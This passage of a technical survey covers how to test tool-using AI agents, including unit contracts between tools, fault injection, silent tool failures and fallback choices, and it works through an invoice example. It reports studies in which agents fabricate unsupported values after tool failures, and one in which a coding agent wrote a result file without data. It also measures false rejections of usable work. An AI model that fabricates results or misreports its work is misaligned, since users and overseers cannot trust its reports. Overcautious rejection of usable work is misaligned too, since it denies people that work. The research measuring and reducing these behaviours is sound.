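The rule applies whether the model, the orchestrator or an extra tool performs the conversion. If the model reads the total directly and never calls the crop tool, the case does not test the pair of tools. The benchmark should count such cases separately, not as passes or failures.

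LACUNA used a similar design to test its compiler. It combined surrounding code with about 400 snippets, some that should run and some that the compiler should reject, and every case gave the intended result. Those cases test whether the compiler applies its rules. Running the test on an agent instead would also show whether the agent recognises a mismatch that no rule blocks.

The same pairs can help developers decide whether contracts are worthwhile. In one version of the test, the agent gets the contract as machine-readable fields, and in another it gets the same facts only in the tools' written descriptions. If a model does equally well on both, the extra fields add little for that model.

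### Missed mismatches and false rejections

A single pass rate would hide the difference between a careless system and an overcautious one. Let A be the number of pairs to accept, C the number to convert and R the number to reject. Let M be the number of mismatched pairs for which the consumer ran with a wrong value, and F the number of usable pairs that the system rejected. Then

missed-mismatch rate = M / (C + R)

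false-rejection rate = F / (A + C)

A system that accepts everything has a false-rejection rate of zero and misses every mismatch. One that rejects everything has the opposite result.

Suppose a system gets 300 pairs, 100 of each kind:

| Right response | Passed on unchanged | Converted correctly | Converted wrongly | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 94 | – | 2 | 4 |
| Convert | 12 | 76 | 5 | 7 |
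| Reject | 18 | – | 3 | 79 |

The system passes 249 pairs, or 83%. Its missed-mismatch rate is (12 + 5 + 18 + 3) / 200, or 19%, and its false-rejection rate is (4 + 7) / 200, or 5.5%. The two remaining failures are matching values that the system spoiled by converting them unnecessarily, and they should be counted separately.

False rejections matter more in practice than these rates suggest, because most hand-overs probably match. If 50 of 1,000 hand-overs were mismatched, this system would miss about 10 of them and reject about 38 of the 950 matching ones. The seven-step invoice chain has six hand-overs, so if the system wrongly rejects 4% of matching pairs and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 22% of runs in which nothing was wrong.

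Which error does more harm depends on the consumer. A missed mismatch before a crop may only waste a call, but one before the spreadsheet changes the accounts. The benchmark should therefore report both rates for each level, and separately for consumers that change something outside the run. Each group also needs enough pairs. A system that misses none of 20 mismatches could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. If it misses none of 100, the limit falls to about 3%.

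### Are detailed types worth the cost?

Someone has to write a contract for each tool, and many existing tools describe their units only in prose or not at all. The work grows with the number of tools, not the number of pairs. Firefly's 993 tools form 985,056 ordered pairs but would need only 993 contracts. Using a common form also reduces the number of converters. Four box conventions would need 12 direct converters, but only 6 if every conversion goes through one of the four, pixel corners.

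PlanBench-XL uses 56 datatypes for 1,665 tools, which suggests that a small vocabulary can cover many tools. However, PlanBench-XL defined the datatypes first and generated the tools from them, all for one kind of business. Labelling other people's existing tools would be harder, and different developers might use the same label for different things.

Incomplete declarations can also cause false rejections. Liu built a checker that looks for missing parts, such as a model or a prompt, in agent configuration files. In a sample of 50 errors it reported in real projects, 23 were false alarms because the part it reported missing was in Python code or an environment variable. When the checker could also read the Python code, it cleared 22 of those 23. A contract checker would face the same problem with a crop tool that uses pixels in its code but doesn't declare them in its schema.

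LACUNA provides some evidence on the drawbacks of strict checking during a run. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par, but the 14-point gap is well outside the sampling error of about ±5 points. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of the code the model wrote. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 3.2% on retail tasks and 89% on telecom tasks.

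The type checks may account for only part of the gap, because the LACUNA agent also had to write Scala programs instead of simple tool calls. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. Contracts between ordinary tools would not require the model to write in an unfamiliar language, so the gap could be much smaller, but these results do not measure it.

A benchmark can avoid much of the work that contracts require, since it needs them only for the tools it contains. The systems it tests don't need contracts. An agent passes if it notices the fractions and multiplies them by the image size, whatever method it uses.

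### A value can have the right type and still be false

*LACUNA* states the other main objection in its limitations section: "Well-typed is not correct." If a rate service returns an exchange rate of 1.01 instead of 1.10, the result still has the right data type, currencies and date, so no contract between the service and the converter would reveal the error. To see how an agent responds to such errors, a test has to inject wrong values that are well-formed.

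False values may also be the more common problem. In the OpenVLHarness analysis, wrong or missing information from a tool caused 75% of failures on counting and locating objects, far more than unusable or ignored results did. Many of these images were crowded, and the detector missed objects or merged several into one. Its boxes could still have had the right form and units. The figures come from one small model in a system that already presents results carefully, so the proportions could differ in a chain of tools from different developers.

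The two problems are also harder to separate in practice than in a definition, because a mismatch at one hand-over can become a false value at the next. In one OpenVLHarness run, the detector found 134 objects when the agent searched for "pill" and 72 when it searched for "round pill". The agent then had a program combine the two sets, and the program reported a total of zero, probably because it had failed to decode the outlines of the pills, which the system stores in compressed form. That failure would be a mismatch at level 3, but the next step received only a valid whole number.

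The agent recovered because a result of zero was impossible after two successful searches. It asked for a new program that compared the boxes instead of the outlines, found five pills missing from the first set, and gave the correct total, 139. A type check on the program's output would have accepted the zero, but a check on how the program read the outlines might have caught the mistake earlier.

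For the invoice, whether the text reader's hand-over passes the type test depends on the parser's contract. Passing on "1.250,00" unchanged fails if the contract covers only American formats, but passes if it also covers European ones. In the second case, only other evidence can show that 1.25 is wrong.

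## What do agents do when a tool is made to fail?

Agents usually notice a tool failure that comes with an error message, but they often accept a wrong value that comes without one. Researchers study this with fault injection, deliberately making a tool fail or return a wrong result. Most of the evidence comes from text-based agents, though some experiments do something similar with image tools.

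### How fault injection works

The evaluator puts a small program between the agent and its tools. Iannillo and colleagues built one called MCP-Injector, which handles every tool call in four steps:

1. It reads the tool's name and the arguments.
2. It decides whether to inject a fault, and which one, using a list of faults and their probabilities.
3. It forwards the call and alters the result, or it returns an error, a late result or nothing at all.
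4. It logs what it did.

The agent then carries on, and the evaluator compares the run with one in which the same program passed every result on unchanged.

The right response depends mainly on two properties of the fault. An explicit failure comes with an error message or another visible signal, while a silent failure looks like a normal result. A transient fault goes away, and a permanent one returns on every call. In the invoice example, the text reader should return "1.250,00 €", and it can fail in all four ways:

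| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The reader times out once. A second call works. | The reader always times out. The agent has to read the total another way, or stop. |
| Silent | The reader returns "1.520,00 €" once. A second call returns a different amount. | The reader returns "1.520,00 €" every time. A second call seems to confirm it. |

If nobody notices the swapped digits, the spreadsheet shows $1,672. Repeating the call is enough to get past a transient timeout, but it makes the wrong result of a permanent silent fault more convincing. To catch the permanent fault, the agent needs other evidence, such as the item prices of €800 and €450.

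A fault can't affect a run if the agent never makes the call that would trigger it. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 MCP-Injector runs with faults switched on, in some cases because the agent answered without calling any tool. Counting such runs as recoveries would reward agents for not using their tools.

### ToolMaze: four kinds of fault on the same tasks

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated text-based tools and 400 tasks. A quarter of the tasks are chains with one route to the goal. The others offer alternatives, from a substitute for one step to several branching points. Each task runs once without faults and once with each of the four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 test cases.

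The benchmark fixes in advance which step fails and what the tool returns, so every model gets the same fault. If several tools could do that step, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, and the others keep working. The silent faults have a normal structure but contain something an attentive agent could notice, such as a negative stock count or two facts that contradict each other, and some leave out a required field.

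The agent has to finish a task with a transient fault to solve it. If the fault is permanent and there is no other way to finish the task, the right response is to stop and report the problem. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the nine models solved, with and without a warning in the prompt that tools may fail.

| Model | Warned | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
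|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | – | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | – | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

Without a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 77% to about 6% under silent faults. With a warning, it scored 25% to 28%, about a third of its score without faults. The warning almost completely fixed its problem with transient errors.

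The warning included instructions to be careful and to stop and report if no approach worked, whereas the standard prompt included only an instruction to complete every part of the task. Some of the gain under permanent faults may therefore come from permission to stop. That can't explain the gain under transient silent faults, where the agent had to finish. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so their results don't show how often a warned agent would reject a correct result.

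The recovery rate counts only runs in which the fault occurred. With the warning, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of transient explicit faults and 38% of permanent ones. For silent faults, the averages were about 28% for transient faults and about 18% for permanent ones.

ToolMaze also measures how efficiently an agent recovers. Let c be the number of calls that the agent makes after the faulty response, and c* the smallest number that would have been enough. The cost of a successful run is

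1 − c*/c

and a failed run always costs 1. Suppose the invoice reader times out once. The shortest recovery takes four calls: read again, parse, convert and write. An agent that reads the total three times before going on makes six calls, at a cost of 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. Under permanent silent faults, the average cost was above 0.7. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of many unnecessary calls, but most of these runs failed, and a failed run costs 1 even if it is short.

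### Faults weighted by what developers report

ToolMaze weights all four kinds of fault equally. Iannillo and colleagues instead weighted MCP-Injector's faults by the problems they found in the 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects. As a result, explicit errors carry 71% of the weight. Permanent faults carry 91%, perhaps partly because people are more likely to report a problem that keeps coming back.

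The experiment tested two models and three agent frameworks on 25 tasks under three conditions: no injector, an injector that changed nothing, and an injector with faults. It repeated each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. A judge model scored the results. With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Yet in 88% to 97% of the runs with faults, depending on the model and framework, the agent still returned an answer without timing out or crashing. An operator who tracked only how many runs finished would notice little of the damage.

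The lower scores don't all reflect poor decisions by the agents. Each task had tools from only one server, and nearly all the faults were permanent, so some tasks may have become impossible. Scores fell by 97% on a task that needed live data about games but by only 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do without a tool.

The two models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B (about 20 and 120 billion parameters), kept about the same share of their fault-free scores. The estimated difference was −0.009, but the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so the larger model could be noticeably better or worse. ToolMaze also suggests that size helps less with faults than with ordinary tasks. Across its six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in success without faults, but only a 5-point rise in recovery. These models come from different developers, so size isn't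 the only difference between them.

The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost the fewest points. Those built with a framework that plans several calls in advance lost 0.93 points more than LangChain's, and those built with OpenAI's Agents SDK lost 0.84 more, though only the first difference was statistically significant, and barely so. The planning framework also made more calls and met 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, which may explain its larger loss. After a failure, it tended to switch to another tool. The other two stopped calling tools more often than they tried again.

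### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

An agent can fail because it never noticed the fault, or because it noticed and had no good response. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measures these two causes separately, using six older models and 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL. Each run contained at most one injected fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. The first three came with an error message. The wrong values had the right type and format, but a number might be off by 20% to 60%, or a list might lack an item. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded those in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694 for analysis.

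A judge model read the tool's result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether there was a fault. It judged that agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit fault and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. It judged the same in 26.8% of trials where no fault was injected and the call had worked.

This baseline matters because some agents would have reported a problem even if the value had been right. If that happens equally often with right and wrong values, the share of silent faults that agents actually noticed is

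(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

The same calculation gives 88% for explicit faults. Agents detected the three explicit faults at almost the same rate, between 91% and 92%, although the faults require different responses. Agents seem to react more to the error message than to the content of the result.

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated environment with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Agents vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silent fault matched almost as often, at 60.4%, and only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%. The injected value changed only what the agent read, not the stored data, so an agent could tell the user something false and still leave the environment in the right state. In the invoice chain, the wrong amount goes into the spreadsheet, so the same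 comparison would detect the error.

Half of the models were reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before they act. They noticed faults 9.3 points less often than the standard versions from the same families, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both versions recovered at about the same rate. The comparison covers only three pairs of models, so these results may not hold for reasoning models in general.

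Kraishan also told one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of silent faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The warning in ToolMaze helped much more, but it was more specific about what to look for. ToolMaze's silent faults are also easier to recognise. A stock count can't be negative, but a number that is 20% too high may look normal.

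### How a wrong value spreads

Nothing signals to the invoice parser, or to the steps after it, that "1.520,00 €" might be wrong. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests how this kind of error spreads, using a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The prompt either told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that a tool had failed or gave it a wrong value from an earlier step, which the benchmark calls context pollution. When told of a tool failure, the model did the calculation itself and got the right final answer in all 30 runs. It never got the right final answer with polluted context, and retrying didn't help because the wrong value was still in the context.

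Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the failure under polluted context is partly built into the test, because later steps use the wrong value and the model has nothing to compare it with. In a further experiment, they gave the system the correct earlier value and allowed it to fix mistakes. It recovered from 67% of hidden faults, a group that included polluted context. When it was allowed to fix mistakes but did not have the correct value, it recovered from only 8%. So the model failed mainly because it lacked evidence to check the value against. An agent can find some of that evidence in an invoice that lists its item prices, if it looks at them.

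A tool can also return a correct result for the wrong request. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) changed one argument in a model's first tool call before the tool received it. The new value still fitted the schema; for example, a request for the weather in London became one for Manchester. Seven older models did the same simulated text-based tasks with and without this change, giving 1,085 pairs of runs.

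The change raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the injected run had at least one working call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats the second comparison as descriptive because the injection can affect which runs meet those conditions. Altogether, 286 tasks went from right to wrong. In 157 of them, the agent called the right tools but never repeated the altered call with the correct argument.

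A benchmark's scoring method can hide nearly all of this effect. Errors rose by 22 points when a program checked the calls and values, but by only 2.5 points when three judge models scored the answers. The judges compared each answer with a reference that described the task but didn't contain the correct value, so they couldn't tell that a temperature belonged to the wrong city.

Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 injected runs, so there was usually no call to change. The small rise in its error rate, from 94.9% to 95.4%, is therefore little evidence that it can handle a changed argument.

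### Silent failures in working software

Silent failures also occur without anyone injecting them. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) examined 15 scientific databases and analysis tools available to agents through the ToolUniverse platform. People confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. Of these failures, 52 came from the tools' programming interfaces and 25 from the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent.

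In one case, an interface left an organism's name blank although the database's own website displayed it. In another, a wrapper dropped the field that shows which submissions count towards a genetic variant's overall classification. Agents sometimes added their own errors. One received a score on a logarithmic scale and described it as a general measure of confidence.

Singh and colleagues chose tools and test cases where the documentation already suggested a problem, so the 91 cases don't give a failure rate. The cases also include functions that a website offers but its API lacks, so not every case is a wrong result that looks normal.

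The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 occurrences. MCP-Injector can't reproduce this, because it has no fault that shortens a result or leaves part of it out. ToolMaze and Kraishan's experiment both include such faults. Omissions can be harder to notice than a wrong number, because everything the agent sees may be correct.

### When an image tool returns the wrong picture

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), whenever a model requests part of a photo, the cropping tool silently returns a crop of the same shape from a random place in that photo. The table gives results for five of the six models on V*, the benchmark about small objects in large photos.

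| Model | Accuracy without tools | With correct crops | With random crops | Random-crop runs that hit the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes and Thyme look robust because their accuracy hardly depended on what the crops contained. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B did worse because they responded to the content. They often detected that a crop didn't match their request and requested another, until many runs reached the limit on tool calls. Mini-o3 would have done far better if it had stopped using the tool, since it scored 82.3% with the full photo alone.

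Part of this fall comes from runs that ended without an answer. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at the call limit, accuracy rose but stayed well below the level with correct crops. They also replaced single crops while keeping the rest of the run the same. For each version, they calculated

g = P(correct answer) − P(most likely wrong answer)

and subtracted the value with the random crop from the value with the real one. The average difference was 0.05 for DeepEyes, 0.06 for Mini-o3 and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL-8B. A typical crop therefore contributed little for Mini-o3, which suggests that its large fall owes a lot to the repeated calls.

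A false text report can also override visual evidence. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B photos of objects that were clearly present, along with a fake detector result. When the fake result was a detection, the model gave a 99.3% probability that the object was visible. That fell to 14.2% when the fake result was that nothing had been found. Telling the model to distrust tool results that contradict the image raised the probability only to 46.1%.

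Ordinary tool errors had a smaller effect. In 309 cases, the model's answer was right before it called a tool that gave a wrong result. The answer became wrong in 43 of them, or 13.9%. Liu and colleagues call this a rough estimate because two rounds of automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the cases. The fake detector result directly contradicted the answer to the question, which many ordinary errors probably don't do.

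Comparing the tool's result with the model's own reading of the image can miss errors, because a problem with the image can mislead both. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an agent that examines pictures of skin. The tool and the model were both wrong in 71% of the faulty cases in one set-up and 43% in another. The agent chose between only two labels, so whenever both were wrong they agreed, and the comparison missed the error.

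### Training a model to check its tools

*Think, Look, and Revise* (Cheng, Goel and Bilen, 2026) introduces ReVISE, a method that trains small multimodal models to check the results of four image tools: object detection, zooming, edge detection and depth estimation. The training examples include runs where the model accepts a correct result, rejects a wrong one and calls a tool again, or relies on its own view of the image instead. The model then learns further by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers and accurate bounding boxes.

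Training with ReVISE raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score from 76.5% to 92.9% on a counting benchmark and from 74.4% to 86.2% on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations. ReVPT, an earlier method that trains models to use image tools, reached 88.9% and 84.2% on the same benchmarks. ReVISE lowered scores on some other tests, including MathVista, a visual maths benchmark, where the score fell from 68.1% to 65.2%.

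These gains are in final-answer accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues did not inject faults at chosen points. One of their rewards is also a weak measure of checking, because the model gets a point if its answer is correct and its reasoning contains the word "re-examine", whether or not a tool result was wrong. Adding this reward improved scores on visual tasks, but injecting faults would test more directly whether the model can tell good tool results from bad ones.

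### Faults that a multimodal test needs

Random crops and false detector reports cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Zhou and colleagues' failure categories for OpenVLHarness also include missed or invented boxes and wrong transcriptions. A test of multimodal tool chains would need faults like these in images, video and audio, with evidence that an attentive agent could use to notice them.

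| Tool | Injected fault | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | A box around the line above the total | The crop shows a different line |
| Crop tool | A crop from another part of the photo | The requested object is missing |
| Text reader | "1.520,00 €" instead of "1.250,00 €" | The item prices add up to €1,250 |
| Frame extractor | A video frame from ten seconds too late | A clock in the picture, or the transcript |
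| Speech recogniser | A transcript that stops after 60 of 90 seconds | The last time stamp and the length of the recording |
| Speech recogniser | Two speakers with their names swapped | One speaker addresses the other by name |

A smaller error can do more damage. If a shifted box misses the total completely, the text reader returns nothing useful, so the agent has a reason to look again. But if the box cuts off only the "1." at the start of the total, the text reader returns "250,00 €", which looks like a normal amount, and the spreadsheet shows $275.

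The usual measure of box accuracy would not flag this shift. If a box moves sideways by a fraction d of its width, its overlap with the correct box, as a share of the area they cover together, is

(1 − d) / (1 + d)

If a shifted bounding box cuts off two of the ten characters, it has moved by about 20% of its width, so its overlap with the correct box is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Many object-detection benchmarks would count that as correct because they accept any overlap above 50%. The size of an injected fault should therefore depend on how it affects the next step, not just on the distance in pixels.

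The injector also has to change every copy of the result. If the model receives the correct crop but the text reader receives the wrong file, the test instead measures how the system handles conflicting copies. A test should treat a damaged photo separately from a damaged crop, because the model can still check a damaged crop against the original photo.

### How far the text results carry over

The results for explicit errors probably carry over best to multimodal agents. A timeout message is much the same whether the tool looks up the weather or reads a photo, and the same orchestrator code can handle both. A multimodal model may also be able to recover by trying to read the photo itself.

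The text results on silent faults are a reason to expect trouble with images and audio, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it occurs. Access to the original photo should make a misread total easier to notice. But Qwen3-VL-30B followed a false report instead of the photo, and Mini-o3 kept requesting new crops when it could have answered without them. Some systems also pass a crop or recording directly from one tool to the next, so the model never receives it.

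Another reason for caution is that newer models may notice more faults and handle them better. The text experiments include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but not the leading models of December 2026, and the image experiments mostly use small open models.

A more direct comparison would give one agent the same invoice as a photo and as typed text. In both versions, the reading tool would return 1,520 instead of 1,250, and the item prices would be available. The difference in how often the agent catches the error would show how much the invoice's form matters for that agent.

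## What counts as correct fallback behaviour?

A fallback is what a system does when its first attempt fails. The right fallback may be to try again or to give up, so a benchmark can score it only if its makers know what was still possible after the failure. Researchers have studied these choices mainly in text-based agents.

### Five options

After a tool fails, an agent can:

- retry the call, either unchanged or with a corrected argument
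- switch to an equivalent tool
- deliver a reduced result and say what is missing
- ask the user for information or a decision
- stop and report the problem.

The right choice depends mainly on four questions.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Will the fault persist? | A retry can get past a short outage but not a missing permission. |
| Does an equivalent tool exist? | If the text reader is down, a multimodal model may be able to read the photo itself, but only if it reads that photo accurately enough. |
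| Could the first call have taken effect? | If so, the agent has to check before it makes the same change again. |
| What would a wrong result cost? | A high cost is a reason to ask or stop instead of delivering something uncertain. |

Error messages only partly answer the first question. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts them into four kinds. After a transient error, such as a rate limit, the agent should repeat the same request. A fixable error identifies an argument that the agent should correct. After an unrecoverable error, such as denied access, the agent should stop and tell the user. The fourth kind is ambiguous. If a file is missing, for example, the agent may need to try another path or report the problem.

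Agents often choose badly even when a good option exists. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. Every task still had at least one route to the right answer, but the best model solved only 51%. After the first failed call, the models retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs. Neither frequent retrying nor frequent switching was associated with high accuracy.

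In a further test with five models and 200 tasks, ten extra rounds of interaction after a failure raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points. A short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main difficulty. However, some hints may also have come close to giving away the solution.

### A currency converter that is down

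Suppose the invoice agent has read €1,250 correctly, but the currency converter fails because it is temporarily unavailable. A conversion changes nothing outside the run, so the agent can safely retry once or twice after a short pause.

If the converter is still down, the agent can switch to another service that gives the same kind of rate for the same date. Last month's stored rate is not equivalent, but it could still give a useful reduced result for a rough budget if the agent states the date of the rate. For a payment, the agent should enter the amount in euros, leave the dollar field empty and say that the conversion is missing, or ask the user which rate to use. It should not make up a rate, even if the guess turns out to be right.

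### A spreadsheet write that times out

Now suppose the conversion works, but the write to the spreadsheet times out. The row may be in the sheet, with only the confirmation lost. Let p be the probability that it is there, D the cost of a duplicate row and M the cost of a missing one. The expected costs of the two obvious responses are

write again without checking: pD  
assume that the write worked: (1 − p)M

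Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first write succeeded, a duplicate costs $100 to sort out, and a missing row costs $50. Writing again then costs $60 on average, and assuming success costs $20. Looking for the invoice number in the sheet usually costs far less than either. If the row is there, the task is finished. If it isn't, the agent can write it again, as long as the first request can't still go through. If the agent can't read the sheet, it should report that the row may or may not exist.

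Switching tools doesn't avoid the problem. If the first write did work and the agent then puts the row in a backup spreadsheet, the invoice is recorded twice.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) formally models this situation by separating what happened in the outside world from what the agent's software has recorded. If the outcome of a call is unknown, repeating the call risks a duplicate, and carrying on risks a missing result. Undoing the call is also risky. For example, the agent could refund a payment that never went through. Waiting creates no new error but leaves the task unfinished.

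Their model also covers failures in which every call works. In one example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, which leaves the user with a non-refundable flight and no trip. A log of these calls contains no errors, so a test of fallback has to check what remains in the outside world afterwards.

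MCP gives agents little help in choosing a fallback. A server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but according to Trofimov and Novikov, the standard annotations have no field for how to check whether an earlier call took effect or how to undo it. In their July 2026 census of 98,291 tools on public servers, 26% had no annotations at all. Excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools, the share was 47%.

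### Repeating a call safely is not the same as recovering

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Retrying such an operation is safe, but Xu (2026) found in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* that the system may still be unable to determine what happened. Xu replayed 96 saved model responses through several versions of an orchestrator and injected crashes, lost responses and other faults. No model chose how to respond to a fault, so the results apply only to the orchestrator.

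The full version records each action before sending it and gives it a fixed identifier, which the target system uses to reject duplicates. After a failure, it checks the target to see whether the action took place. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, this version never repeated an effect, while three simpler versions each repeated an effect in 117 trials.

Xu then switched off only the check after a failure. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action had taken effect, the orchestrator could not determine whether it had. With the check on, it could do so every time. In the invoice example, an orchestrator without the check would avoid adding a second row but might report a failure even though the first row was in the accounts. A target that answers a repeated request with the original result would also resolve this uncertainty,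 as Trofimov and Novikov note, but one that only discards duplicates would not.

A second experiment, with lost or delayed responses, shows that the kind of write matters too. The table gives the results for each simpler version, with the equivalent write for the invoice.

| Kind of write | Equivalent for the invoice | Trials with a repeated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Add a new row | 32 of 32 |
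| Insert or overwrite | Write to the row with this invoice number | 34 of 34 |
| Guarded change | Write only if the invoice is still marked "not entered" | 0 of 34 |

Repeating an overwrite leaves the same final value, so it may do no harm. If the change is guarded, the target rejects the second attempt, and an agent could mistake that rejection for evidence that the first attempt failed.

These trials reuse 24 constructed cases and a local test database, so the counts are not failure rates for live services. The full version of the protection completed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when it couldn't save its own records. The protection may be worth these drawbacks for a payment but not for a currency conversion.

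### Agents make up results after a failure

An agent may also hide a failure by giving an answer that its tools don't support. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this happens. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has 30 tasks that involve real files, databases and a local web server. Each task has an alternative route to the answer. Four agents completed 2,100 runs, each with one of nine kinds of fault.

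| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

A fabricated answer is a wrong or unsupported value presented as fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. Counting only correct answers would miss this difference.

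Partial-data faults led to the most fabrication, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a tool returned only half of the rows in a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750. The fabrication rate is probably higher when data is actually incomplete, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

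Kaynar and colleagues also changed only the content of the faulty result, which made a large difference to how often agents fabricated. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable.

When a persistent fault came with a visible error, agents that had retried at least three times made things up less often (7.0%) than those that had retried once or not at all (20.7%). When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents rarely called it again. They accepted the result and built an answer on it, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion".

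They then added a monitor that runs alongside the agent. After an error, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches each step and can suggest a correction. Before the agent answers, a program checks whether the main values appear in any tool result and recalculates simple totals. A model then checks whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

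With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. On partial data, however, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the step-by-step supervision starts only after a visible error and the wrong answer often matches the incomplete data. If a bad crop turns the invoice total into "250,00 €", for example, a wrong answer of 250 matches the tool result. The recalculation also rejected some correct answers that needed a further step, such as a converted total, so it could reject a correct answer on this invoice even when nothing had failed.

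A simpler measure, telling the agent never to make up values, lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial data, where the agent has to notice that something is missing before it can report it.

### The same error can lead to a different response

The way an orchestrator presents an error also affects what the model does next. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open models. In their first study, five of the six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases when a transient error stayed in the tool's message, as it normally does. The same five almost always retried it when the orchestrator moved the error into a note after the user's request.

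But this also removed the failed call from the conversation. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors, but after only 2% when the failed call was removed, even with a note telling it to stop. When the orchestrator kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, the model stopped every time.

This last format raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from Kraishan's experiment. The orchestrator had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. Software that knew the exact fault did another 17 to 19 points better.

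Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent tasks in which a data service refused access. Without the new format, the agent wrote a result file in 5 of 12 runs, despite having no data. With the format, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The samples are small, but the results are a good reason for a benchmark that compares models to present errors to all of them in the same way.

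In this format, transient errors come with a note that a retry should succeed, but following that advice for a spreadsheet write could duplicate a row. Woo and colleagues recommend it only for calls that are safe to repeat.

### What self-healing orchestrators add

Some orchestrators choose the fallback themselves. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes one that classifies a failure and then picks a matching response. The orchestrator retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed argument, replaces stale data, and compares sources that disagree. It also limits the number of attempts, the time and the cost, and has a verifier check the result.

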